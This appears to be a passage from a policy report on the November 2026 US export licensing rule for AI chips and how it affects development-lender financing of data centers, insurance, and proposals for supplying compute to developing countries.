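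BIS has its best chance of success with large operators because it can threaten their future supplies. A company that has borrowed heavily for a data center cannot easily survive being cut off from Nvidia. The threat matters much less to a shell company that smugglers set up for a few shipments and then abandon. The rule may therefore work better against large rentals, most of them previously legal, by established cloud companies than against smuggling, which was already a crime.

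Bureaucracy Times also doubts that anyone can tell how well the rule will work. A fall in recorded shipments to Malaysia could mean less diversion, but it could also mean that honest Malaysian companies have given up on licenses or that smugglers have moved to another country. BIS could make the results easier to judge by publishing how many licenses it grants and refuses in each of the five countries, how long decisions take, and how many missing chips its inspectors find.

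## What the new licenses mean for projects that development lenders finance

Development lenders can lose money if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a chip license, even though they do not apply for the licenses themselves. The risk depends mostly on who the tenant is and whether the lease requires the tenant to pay rent before its chips arrive.

### A Malaysian or Brazilian site with an American tenant

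Suppose a colocation company borrows from IFC to build a 50-megawatt data center in Johor or São Paulo and leases all of it to Microsoft. Microsoft's supplier needs no license to send chips to either country, though it must report the shipments. The colocation company and IFC do not have to file anything, and licensing should not delay Microsoft's rent payments.

Microsoft could still need a license under the other half of the November 2026 rule, because the exclusion for American companies covers only the license for the five named countries. The other license applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other D:5 countries. Cloud companies often run several data centers in one area as a single system, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together. If BIS did, Microsoft's Chinese customers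 could pass the threshold without renting much in any one building.

In that case Microsoft's supplier could apply for a license, or Microsoft could limit what those customers rent. Either way, Microsoft would owe rent on the building and could easily afford it. The lender's main remaining worry is that the United States could narrow the exclusion during a loan of ten years or more.

### The same site with a local or Chinese tenant

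If the tenant is a Malaysian or Brazilian cloud company that buys its own chips, the seller must apply for a license. BIS will review these applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to know how long BIS will take or how often it will refuse. Earlier American controls on computers sometimes caused long delays. According to the Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, by 1987 the Reagan administration had spent years debating whether India could buy a supercomputer. It then licensed a mid-powered one. Two years later, the next administration had the same debate about Brazil.

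A Chinese tenant such as BytePlus faces a presumption of denial if it buys the chips, but case-by-case review if it rents them. The exception for recommender systems could exempt it from the data center license. EconoTimes reports that this exception comes with reporting requirements and that the computing must be "exclusively" for recommender systems, so also using the chips to train a chatbot would end the exception.

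The colocation company has no part in the original sale, but it might need a license if its tenant later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. BIS requires that license from the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". If "owner" includes the owner of the building, IFC's borrower could be responsible for a tenant's customer it has never dealt with. BIS might also restrict later shipments to the whole site, including chips for other tenants.

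Sites with both American and Chinese tenants therefore remain legal but are harder to finance. EconoTimes cites two consultants, Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale, who wrote that companies in Malaysia and Singapore had tried to work with both the American and Chinese technology industries and were finding this harder to do. EconoTimes also notes that the rule sets tests for particular shipments and uses, and does not appear to require every company in the region to leave the Chinese market.

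Even if a license is refused, the tenant could use the building for ordinary servers, or for Huawei's AI chips if it could get enough of them and accepted the legal risk that BIS warned about in 2025. But ordinary servers use much less power per rack, so the owner might have paid for more cooling and electrical equipment than the tenant needs.

### A loan repaid from rent

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A 50-megawatt data center in Johor costs $450 million, of which the owners put in $150 million and a group of lenders $300 million. The loan carries 7 percent interest and runs for 12 years, with equal payments of about $37.8 million a year. The tenant pays for its own electricity and owes rent of $100 a month for each kilowatt:

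50,000 kilowatts × $100 × 12 months = $60 million a year

Running the building costs $10 million a year, which leaves $50 million for the lenders:

$50 million ÷ $37.8 million = 1.32

Bankers call this the debt service coverage ratio. If it is below 1, the data center does not earn enough to make its loan payments. Lenders usually want a margin, so suppose they bar the owners from taking profits when the ratio is below 1.2 and require a reserve of $18.9 million, enough for six months of payments.

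| What happens in the first year | Rent, $ million | Ratio | Left after loan payments, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips arrive on time | 60 | 1.32 | 12.2 |
| License takes six months, and rent starts only when the chips arrive | 30 | 0.53 | −17.8 |
| BIS refuses, and the building stays empty | 0 | Below 0 | −47.8 |
| BIS refuses, and ordinary servers fill 40 percent of the space | 24 | 0.37 | −23.8 |
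| BIS refuses, and an American company takes all the space at 20 percent less rent | 48 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| BIS refuses, but the lease makes the original tenant pay anyway | 60 | 1.32 | 12.2 |

The reserve would cover a delay of six months but not seven. If the building stayed empty, the reserve would run out in less than five months, and the owners would have to put in more money or default.

After a default, the lenders could sell the building and would get all their money back if it sold for at least $300 million, two-thirds of what it cost. If it sold for only $240 million, they would lose $60 million, or 20 percent of the loan, and a development bank that had lent $100 million of the total would lose $20 million. The owners would lose their entire $150 million. A lender with quasi-equity, like the $20 million that IFC proposed for YCO's parent company in the Philippines, would probably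 lose its entire investment too, because senior lenders are repaid first.

The lease can matter more to a lender than BIS's decision, as the last row of the table shows. If the tenant must pay from the day the building is ready, the lender depends on the tenant's finances instead of its license. That clause would protect the lender much less if the tenant were a small Malaysian cloud company, which, unlike ByteDance, probably could not afford to pay for an empty building for years.

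### A small government facility in Africa

Suppose Tanzania's government borrows from IDA to buy eight servers for its hospitals and universities. They contain 64 H100s, which cost about $1.6 million at $25,000 each:

64 × 15,832 TPP = about 1 million TPP

The seller needs no license, because Tanzania is on none of the relevant lists and the buyer is not Chinese. The facility is also far too small to reach the 12 million TPP threshold by itself, whoever uses it. The seller would probably need a license if Huawei bought or operated the servers for the government, as it might in a country where it had built the national data center. The ministry could largely avoid that problem by buying and running the servers itself.

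The result would be different elsewhere in Africa. In Egypt the seller would have to apply for a license. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Libya, both D:5 countries, its application would usually face a presumption of denial. Those governments would do better to rent a few dozen chips in another country.

Small buyers may have more trouble with informal refusals than with formal ones. The Cairo Review argues that technology companies tend to restrict access more than American export rules require. A seller with little to gain from an order of eight servers may turn down an unfamiliar African ministry instead of paying a lawyer to check the rules.

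A delay would not reduce the lender's income, because the government repays IDA from its general budget. The lender can also hold back the money for the servers until they arrive. But the government would still have to pay for the room, the cooling and the staff, and the hospitals would have to wait.

### What lenders can put in a contract

Development banks can influence a project in many ways besides deciding whether to finance it. *Multilateral Development Banks and the Legal Fabric*, an article on the banks' role in AI governance, lists loan agreements, appraisal documents and risk assessments among the instruments the banks use to shape AI systems. A bank could use the same documents to deal with chip licenses.

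For a new building, it makes more sense for the lender to release the loan in stages than to withhold it all until BIS grants the license. The lender could pay for the building and its power connection first, and for the AI cooling only after the tenant has a license or has shown that it does not need one. Withholding the whole loan rarely works because construction takes a year or more and the seller may not be able to apply for the license until it has a firm order.

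The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) could have set such a condition for the BytePlus site, because the building was almost finished when AIIB approved the loan in April 2026. BIS had required licenses for Chinese-owned buyers since 2023, but the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether those buyers still needed them. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS settled the question on May 31, five weeks after AIIB approved the loan.

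Lenders can also screen tenants. They need to know who the tenant's ultimate parent is, because US rules depend on the parent as well as the local subsidiary, and whether the tenant plans to rent its chips to others. They also need to know about the tenant's past shipments. EconoTimes reports that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully. Such a check does not prove wrongdoing, but a landlord would want to know the outcome before leasing a whole building to a company in that position.

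A lender that screens a project before making the loan cannot know who will use the chips in year five. The lender could make the borrower promise to follow export law and require the tenant to report how much computing it provides to companies from D:5 countries. If those reports were in TPP, the lender could see when a tenant was approaching the threshold. A right to inspect the site would help the lender check that the chips were still there, but not what customers were doing with them.

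These promises are awkward to enforce. If a tenant breaks one, the lender may be able to demand immediate repayment, but the borrower would have to find $300 million just as it was losing its main source of income. Allowing, say, 90 days to obtain a license or remove the customer would protect the lender better.

Writing American export policy into a Malaysian loan also raises a political objection. *Multilateral Development Banks and the Legal Fabric* argues that the banks should reflect the needs and values of the communities they work in and avoid a top-down approach driven by the Global North, which is very much what such a loan term looks like. A clause requiring the borrower to obtain any legally required licenses is easier to defend than a ban on Chinese customers, because it does not go beyond the rules that already apply.

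### Insurance against a refused license

MIGA, the World Bank Group's political risk insurer, would almost certainly not pay if the United States refused to license chips for Malaysia. The *Convention Establishing the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency* (1985) ordinarily limits its coverage to losses from war, civil disturbance, or something the host government did or failed to do. The host is the country where the investment is, and it must be a developing country, so it can never be the United States.

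Ibrahim Shihata, the World Bank lawyer who helped design MIGA, wrote that this limit was less restrictive than it might appear. Even on a generous reading, though, a claimant would have to trace the loss to Malaysia's government, and the U.S. government would have made the decision that caused it.

MIGA might pay if Malaysia itself closed a data center. BIS has threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, so the Malaysian government might close a suspicious data center to protect its other chip imports. The owner could then claim expropriation. The claim would probably fail if Malaysia had applied the same reasonable rule to every data center, because the convention excludes general regulation that does not discriminate.

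The convention also lets MIGA's board add other specific political risks, in principle including a foreign government's refusal of a license. The investor and the host government must apply together, and approval takes two-thirds of all votes, from members that hold at least 55 percent of the shares. The other members would be insuring an investor against a decision by the United States, MIGA's largest shareholder. After paying for an expropriation, MIGA can try to recover the money from the host government, but it would have no such claim against the United States, which is not obliged to grant anyone a chip license.

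Private insurers are more flexible, but their standard terms leave much the same gap. Clifford Chance's *A Guide to Political Risk Insurance* (2025) defines "licence cancellation" as the host government's cancellation of a license, permit or contract. Some insurers offer broader cover. Munich Re's *Political risk insurance* lists export and import restrictions as a separate risk, and IRMI's *Contract Frustration Insurance* says that a typical contract frustration policy covers the cancellation of a valid export license.

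A private policy might therefore pay if BIS granted a license and later revoked it. None of these descriptions mentions the refusal of a first application, which is the more likely problem for a new data center. An insurer has good reason to avoid that risk, because everyone knows when the policy starts that the project might not get a license. A lender that wanted this cover would need a policy that named BIS's refusal as an insured event, but Clifford Chance warns that insurance may not be available for every risk.

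The amounts insured are also small for a data center. In *Contract Frustration*, Tokio Marine HCC offers up to $50 million for any one risk, typically pays 90 percent of the loss, and limits cover to seven years when the debtor is a private company. Covering the $300 million loan in the example would take at least six such policies, and they would expire five years before the loan did.

Export credit agencies insure the seller of the chips, which does not help the owner of a data center left without them. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) covers American exporters if a foreign government's actions stop the buyer from paying (Click, 2025, *How EXIM's Export Credit Insurance Protects U.S. Exporters from Political Risks*). The US government's refusal to license an export does not fit that description. UK Export Finance's *Specimen multi contract Export Insurance Policy* (2025) can repay an exporter's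 costs if a change in the law or a political event prevents delivery, but the exporter must have all the required consents before the cover begins.

Credit insurance is more promising because it pays when a borrower defaults, often whatever the reason. On November 30, 2026, IFC announced a $7 billion credit insurance facility with 22 insurers (Shalal, 2026, *World Bank's Private Sector Arm Sets Up $7 Billion Credit Facility*). Commercial banks are looking for similar protection. Barclays wants default cover for more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt (Duarte and Shaw, 2026, *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt*). If IFC can use its facility for data center loans, the insurers would share its losses from a refused license, unless they excluded export controls. Even with this insurance, the owners would lose their equity and the data center in Malaysia would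 be empty.

### What lenders have disclosed

The public documents on these projects do not show whether the lenders have considered any of this. IFC's summary of its YCO investment does not mention export controls, nor does the World Bank's account of the Johor campus that IFC helped Yondr build. AIIB's summary of the BytePlus site does not mention chips. The lenders may have dealt with licenses in the loan agreements, which are normally confidential.

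The World Bank says the Johor campus will strengthen Malaysia's "data sovereignty". Keeping data in Malaysia may give the government more legal control over it. But if the campus needs advanced AI chips, the United States will have a say in which companies can install them.

### Does the exclusion favor American cloud companies?

In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the exclusion gives a landlord a reason to prefer an American tenant. Suppose an American company and a Malaysian one both want the building in the example for the same ten years, but the Malaysian company must wait six months for its license and pays nothing until then. To match the American company's total of $600 million, it would have to pay more each year:

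$600 million ÷ 9.5 years = $63.2 million a year

The rent would be about 5 percent higher, before any extra charge for the risk that a license is refused. Even that increase might not satisfy a lender, because after a refusal the project's income would still cover only about half of the first year's loan payments.

Public money could therefore end up financing buildings for Amazon or Microsoft while local companies struggle to find space. Malaysia and Thailand account for about $703 million, or 43 percent, of the $1.64 billion in development lenders' main data center deals since 2021, counting IFC's loan in Bangkok.

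Lenders already preferred large American tenants before the rule because those tenants were rich and signed long leases, so a rise in American tenants in Malaysia would not prove that the exclusion caused it. Comparing Malaysia with the Philippines or India would give better evidence, since ordinary local companies in those countries can buy the same chips without a license. If local cloud companies kept leasing space in Manila but stopped in Johor, the rule would be a likely reason.

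Local companies also have some room to adapt. The exclusion applies if the final recipient or the end user is American, so a Malaysian company might be able to own chips that it rents entirely to an American customer. This would preserve some local business but would not give Malaysian hospitals or start-ups a local supplier. Singapore's government is looking for ways to give its companies "trusted access" to advanced chips, according to EconoTimes, and Malaysia could try to negotiate something similar.

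The best defense of the exclusion is that American operators carry less risk of diversion. US authorities can demand records from Microsoft's headquarters and prosecute its executives. Microsoft also needs a steady supply of new chips for its data centers worldwide, so it would risk far more than it could gain by secretly sending a few thousand to China. The exclusion also lets BIS save its limited staff for buyers it knows less about.

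This argument is convincing for the largest cloud companies but weaker for American companies in general. The company that pleaded guilty to illegally exporting H100s and H200s was from Texas, although it was a seller rather than a cloud operator. The exclusion depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a new American company with no record could qualify while a Malaysian phone company with decades of experience could not. A test based on past conduct would fit the security argument better.

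American officials also have commercial aims. When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". In an article written before the rule, the Cairo Review asks whether such controls are really about security or economic protectionism. It draws on the philosopher Aaron James to argue that trade rules should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and that limits on AI chips can put developing countries at a further disadvantage. An exclusion based on nationality is more open to this criticism than a license that everyone needs. Still, the bureau reviews local buyers' applications case by case, and the disadvantage would be small if it approved most of them within a few weeks.

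### Banks with American and Chinese shareholders

The United States is the largest shareholder of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and is tied with Japan as the largest at the Asian Development Bank. China is a member of all three and has borrowed heavily from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. A bank's shareholders could therefore disagree over whether to finance a data center with a Chinese tenant.

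Suppose IFC's staff proposed a loan for another site leased to BytePlus. The American director on the board could oppose it as a way around export controls, although the United States alone does not have enough votes to block an ordinary IFC loan. If IFC turned the project down, China could complain that IFC had discriminated against a Chinese company.

MIGA's convention contains a ban on political decisions similar to the World Bank's. MIGA must not let a member's political character influence its decisions, but it may consider "all the circumstances surrounding an investment". A missing chip license is such a circumstance, because the project may fail without the license. A bank could legitimately refuse to finance a building because the tenant might be unable to equip it, but not simply because the tenant is Chinese.

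The bank would have to treat American tenants the same way as Chinese ones to be credibly neutral. Microsoft needs no destination license in Malaysia but does in Viet Nam, so a lender that asked BytePlus for proof of a license in Johor should ask Microsoft for the same proof in Hanoi.

Lenders and BIS could also have a less public dispute over information. A lender that inspected a site might learn how many chips it held and who was using them, which BIS would want to know. MIGA's convention requires its staff to keep such information confidential and forbids member governments from trying to influence them in their work, so a MIGA employee could not hand over the records just because the United States asked for them.

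AIIB has a different political problem. The United States is not a member, but American allies such as Britain, Germany and Australia are. If BIS refused chips for the BytePlus site and the borrower defaulted, those allies would bear part of the loss.

The board disputes described here are hypothetical, but the BytePlus site does face conflicting requirements, because AIIB approved money for a building whose only tenant would need a license for its own advanced American chips. BIS keeps license applications confidential, so it could have refused one for this site or another without the public knowing. The first clear test may come on February 17, 2027. If another company was already renting more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity at the site to BytePlus when BIS published the rule, and BytePlus was using it for more than recommendations, the service needs a license by that date to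 continue without risking the site's future supply of chips.

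## Proposals for supplying compute under security conditions

Lenders and licensing officials would have fewer conflicts over sites like BytePlus's if they settled who may control the chips before construction began. Since 2025, think tanks, academics and members of Congress have proposed several ways to do this. Some proposals would keep the chips under American control, and others would let poorer countries own them under supervision.

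### Renting from American clouds

In December 2025, when the Commerce Department asked for ideas, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed that the American AI Exports Program favor cloud services that US companies operate. An American company would own and run the chips, in the customer's country or elsewhere, and customers such as hospitals and ministries would pay for the computing they used. The company would raise most of the money for the data center, and federal lenders would give such projects preference.

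The operator could check who its customers are, keep basic records of how much they use, and cut off anyone who misuses the service, whereas a buyer that owns its chips can resell them. IFP concedes that Chinese customers could still rent from an American cloud. The November 2026 rule limits such rentals at data centers abroad but seems to leave out those in the United States. A bill described in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but would not require them to report their paying customers.

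Renting is legal almost everywhere and can start quickly from existing data centers, but it is expensive for steady use. Even at $2 an hour, a year's continuous rent for the 64 H100s in the Tanzanian example would come to more than two-thirds of their purchase price:

64 × $2 × 8,760 hours = $1.1 million

If the hospitals and universities needed the chips only a tenth of the time, renting would cost them about $112,000 a year and would be a much better choice.

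A customer that rents computing power can lose the service if American policy changes or the company leaves. To address such worries, IFP proposes building data centers in the customer's country and using confidential computing, a feature of modern AI chips that prevents the cloud company from reading data during processing. Only 33 countries had any public AI cloud within their borders in mid-2025, so more local sites would help governments that must keep data at home. But neither measure would let a customer, such as a Kenyan hospital, keep processing its records if the operator closed its account, even though the records would stay private.

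IFP counts the power to revoke access as a security benefit. It also favors cloud contracts because they "align commercial success with long-term dependence on American infrastructure". A government can reduce the risk of losing access by renting from several companies and keeping backups on its own servers, but the contracts are meant to create some dependence.

### Smaller packages

IFP also wants the program to offer packages much smaller than a data center. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data center in Kenya that would eventually reach one gigawatt, nearly six times the average power that all of Africa's data centers used in 2024. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because of too little demand.

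A ministry could instead buy an "AI in a box", a few servers that arrive with the software installed and can work without an internet connection. The ministry would pay for the servers, perhaps with a loan, and would control them. Chinese companies already sell similar products. Huawei and iFlytek offer one with 16 AI chips and advertise it in nearly 70 countries, though it is unclear whether they have sold any outside China.

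The exports program has moved partway toward this idea by letting consortia formed around a specific foreign deal offer just the layers that the deal requires. An ordinary buyer in Kenya or Tanzania would not need a chip license either. A box could run an AI tutor for a school district but would be too small to support a national AI industry, and its chips would sit idle whenever the ministry had no work for them.

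IFP would put few restrictions on buyers that order fewer than a set number of chips per year. As with the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, smugglers could use shell companies to get around the limit unless officials checked who the buyers were.

### A few countries, in exchange for commitments

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, proposed that the United States concentrate its support on a handful of countries, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. American companies would build data centers there and link them to services the host government needs, such as health care or education. The host governments would help enforce US export controls, adopt security standards for data centers and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. Local companies that received large numbers of chips would also have to cut financial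 ties with US adversaries.

EXIM and DFC, the American export and development lenders, would provide much of the public money. Carnegie also suggests working with the United Arab Emirates and the World Bank. The Bank authorized $117.5 billion in 2024, compared with EXIM's $8.4 billion. Carnegie acknowledges that the Bank's development mandate limits how far Washington can push it to take sides against China. A Bank loan that required Indonesia to remove Huawei equipment for political reasons would raise the charter problems discussed earlier.

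These commitments would restrict a country's foreign policy. Brazil has been strengthening its technological ties with China, and Huawei helped build Indonesia's telephone networks and undersea cables. Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that US export controls and the high cost of Western AI could make China more attractive to developing countries.

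Carnegie replies that Washington should keep its demands narrow and accept some Chinese technology in partner countries. If Washington insisted on more, it might have to settle for smaller partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay. This is sensible, but the offer would be much fairer if it included money to replace the Huawei equipment.

The United States also has more bargaining power now than it may have later. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies probably made about 11 million. Indonesia has no other supplier that could fill a large data center with advanced chips.

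The US government has adopted more of Carnegie's financing ideas than of its proposal to offer finance in exchange for security commitments. Congress raised DFC's ceiling, and EXIM relaxed its domestic content rules for designated AI exports, both as Carnegie had recommended. But in November 2026 BIS imposed license requirements on Brazil and Indonesia and threatened further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, without tying the rule to any offer of finance.

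Concentrating on a few countries leaves out most of the poorest. IFP proposes a similar list of priority countries, chosen partly for having a projected economy of more than $150 billion and a population above 50 million. Malawi, for example, would have to wait for a second phase.

### A pooled international fund

Malawi could apply to an international fund without having to be important to the United States. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General outlined a Global Fund for AI as one option for financing AI in developing countries. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan et al., 2026), a University of Oxford white paper, sets out how to finance compute, data and algorithms together in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Governments, development banks, foundations and companies would supply the money.

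A country would first write an investment case with a budget and targets. A board and independent experts would review it for technical quality, ethics and undue influence. If they approved it, the country would receive funding for about 12 months, after which the reviewers would check progress, adjust the targets and decide on the next payment. For compute, the money could pay for discounted cloud services or for leased chips that the country would eventually own.

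No contributor could hold more than 20 percent of the votes, and no vendor could supply more than 25 percent of the compute purchased. The vendor limit is workable for cloud services but would be very hard to apply to chips, because Nvidia dominates that market.

Velasco and colleagues base these rules on nine existing funds. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, divides its board seats among donors, recipient governments, companies and other groups, and an independent committee must approve each grant. The Global Environment Facility requires agreement from countries that provide 60 percent of the contributions and from 60 percent of all member countries, so a few rich donors cannot decide alone.

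The funds also had problems that an AI fund could repeat. In the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, more than 80 percent of Pfizer-BioNTech doses went through direct deals with rich countries rather than through COVAX, the international pool. An AI fund could have the same trouble buying chips, since it would compete with technology companies that order hundreds of thousands of them. In Liberia, health indicators that donors chose for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria displaced local targets.

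It is less clear that better governance made some of these funds more successful. Velasco and colleagues fault the Global Fund for donor dominance and alleged conflicts of interest, yet AIDS deaths in the countries it supports fell by 73 percent between 2002 and 2023. The amount of funding and the quality of the drugs may have mattered more than who sat on the board. The white paper describes its design as untested for AI.

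Pooled funds can also be slow. Late donor pledges delayed the Green Climate Fund's work. The Adaptation Fund received 2 percent of the proceeds from a carbon credit program but had to rely more on voluntary contributions when the carbon market declined. Velasco and colleagues would ask donors for commitments of three to five years and have the fund keep a reserve covering 12 months of spending. These measures would help an established fund but would not shorten the negotiations needed to create one. As the white paper also recognizes, a country that waits may get more for its money because computing usually gets cheaper.

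The design addresses corruption and donor influence much more than diversion. Audits and records of chip use could reveal missing chips. But the United States could not block a purchase with its votes alone, so it would still rely on chip export licenses. An Egyptian university with a grant from the fund would need one, as it does now.

The fund remains a proposal. Current AI, a coalition of governments, foundations and companies, started in 2025 with $400 million, but that money must cover datasets and open-source tools as well as infrastructure. African leaders have proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. That is about 37 times what development lenders have put into their main data center deals since 2021, and the fund would compete for money with schools, clinics and debt payments.

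### Regional shared data centers

Several countries could also share one data center without waiting for a global fund. In CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, Anjali Kaur calls on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help pay for regional sites in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. The World Bank is the more plausible source, because the IMF normally lends to governments in financial difficulty and does not finance construction.

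Kaur estimates that sharing could cut costs by as much as half compared with separate national projects. She does not show how she reached this figure, but sharing could plausibly save that much on chips by keeping them in use more of the time. Electricity costs would fall less, and members without good internet connections would also have to pay for better ones.

The host country now affects how easily a site can get chips. In Latin America, an ordinary buyer needs a license in Brazil but not in Colombia or Mexico. In Southeast Asia, the Philippines has a similar advantage over Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. In East Africa, three of the East African Community's eight members (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan) are under US arms embargoes. A site in Nairobi could still serve their companies without a license, up to the limit in the November 2026 rule.

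A single shared site is easier to inspect than ten national ones, which matters because BIS has few officers abroad. But the countries sharing it would depend on the host government, which could restrict access during a dispute or a power shortage. A treaty could guarantee each country a minimum amount of computing, although a member such as Uganda would have little recourse if a host such as Kenya broke it. Kaur wants developing countries to help choose projects and oversee safeguards.

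The World Bank's October 2026 plan for shared AI chips in Africa and Latin America is the closest thing to this proposal so far. It would reduce the number of countries with their own AI data center, which some governments will see as a loss even if their researchers get more computing time.

### Approving operators in advance

IFP recommends using BIS's 2024 Data Center Validated End User program as a template for trusted operators. The program requires a security review of the operator instead of a license for each shipment. A Malaysian operator would submit its security plans, promise not to resell the chips, keep records of where they are, report any change of ownership and allow BIS to inspect the site.

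In countries that IFP considers high-risk, including Malaysia and Indonesia, the operator might also have to meet US government cybersecurity standards. The operator would pay for all this, perhaps from a development loan. In response to worries about the burden, IFP says that responsible companies already do most of what the basic program requires. That is probably true of Microsoft, but less likely to be true of a company as small as YCO in the Philippines.

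Operator approvals under the Diffusion Rule lost their legal basis when BIS removed the rule in November 2026. A company that wanted to use the original 2024 program would have to ask BIS how that program fits with the new rule. For the five newly listed countries, BIS took the simpler course of exempting American companies. Advance approval would let a Malaysian company earn similar treatment through its own conduct.

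Governments may dislike having American inspectors in a data center that holds their citizens' data. An independent auditor could count the chips and check the locks for BIS without seeing the data, but the operator would still have to meet standards that another country wrote. Small local companies would also lose out if only large ones could afford the review.

### Chips that report their location

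An advanced chip could help to prove where it is by answering a message from a "landmark" server at a known location. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip in Johor and gets a reply after 2 milliseconds. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber:

2 milliseconds × 200 kilometers ÷ 2 = 200 kilometers

The chip must therefore be within about 200 kilometers by cable. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. For the test to work, the chip must sign its replies with a secret key that smugglers can't copy to another device.

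*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated a delay-based method of location verification on H100s. According to IFP, Nvidia already has location verification on its Blackwell chips. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster they could implement the measures. The accounts may differ partly because a feature for honest customers is much easier to build than one that will defeat a determined smuggler.

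The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow regular inspections, messages from landmark servers, or certification by an American company that controls the chips. Microsoft could therefore certify its own chips in Johor, while a Malaysian owner would need one of the other methods.

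In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that this is too slow and that inspections should be unannounced, so that smugglers have no time to cover up missing chips. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defense package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The House text included it by December 8, but Congress had not yet passed the package (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*).

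The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the tracking feature, including in allied countries. A Kenyan ministry might also worry that an American server could do more to its chips than check their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that the Trump administration has already told officials to explore location verification in its AI plan, but that does little to reassure Kenya. Letting outside experts examine the software and confirm that it sends only the chip's identity and the timing of its reply would help more.

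Chip designers would initially pay for the location-verification feature and probably pass some of the cost on to buyers. The feature could deter physical smuggling, but a chip in Johor would pass the location check even if its owner rented it to a Chinese company.

### Comparing the proposals

The scores below are rough judgments from the point of view of a low- or lower-middle-income country. Five is best in every column, so a five for diversion means the lowest risk.

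| Proposal | Cost | Speed | Local control | Diversion risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-operated cloud | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Small packages | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A few countries, with commitments | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pooled fund | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Regional data center | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Approved local operators | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Locally owned chips that report their location | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

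The pooled fund scores best on cost because donors would pay most of the bill. The two proposals for local ownership at scale score lowest because someone in the country must buy the chips and pay for security or verification. An American cloud scores three because it is cheap for occasional use but expensive for steady use.

A cloud customer can start immediately, and a small package needs only a purchase and a room with reliable power. Regional sites and deals between governments take longer to negotiate, though probably less time than a new global fund. Local operators could move quickly after approval, but the first review might take many months.

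For local control, approved operators score higher than a regional site because the chips belong to a company under the country's own laws. They score below five because BIS could withdraw its approval. Chips that report their location get a three because the owner must accept continuing foreign checks on its hardware. Commitments on Chinese equipment lower the few-countries proposal's score by a point or two, even if the data center is local.

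No proposal scores a five for preventing diversion. Chips are unlikely to be smuggled out of an American cloud, but Chinese customers who disguise their identity are harder to rule out. The pooled fund scores lowest because its design includes no specific protection against diversion. It could fix this by buying only for approved operators or by requiring chips that report their location. Location checks would also help at a regional site, but someone would still have to find out who was renting the chips.
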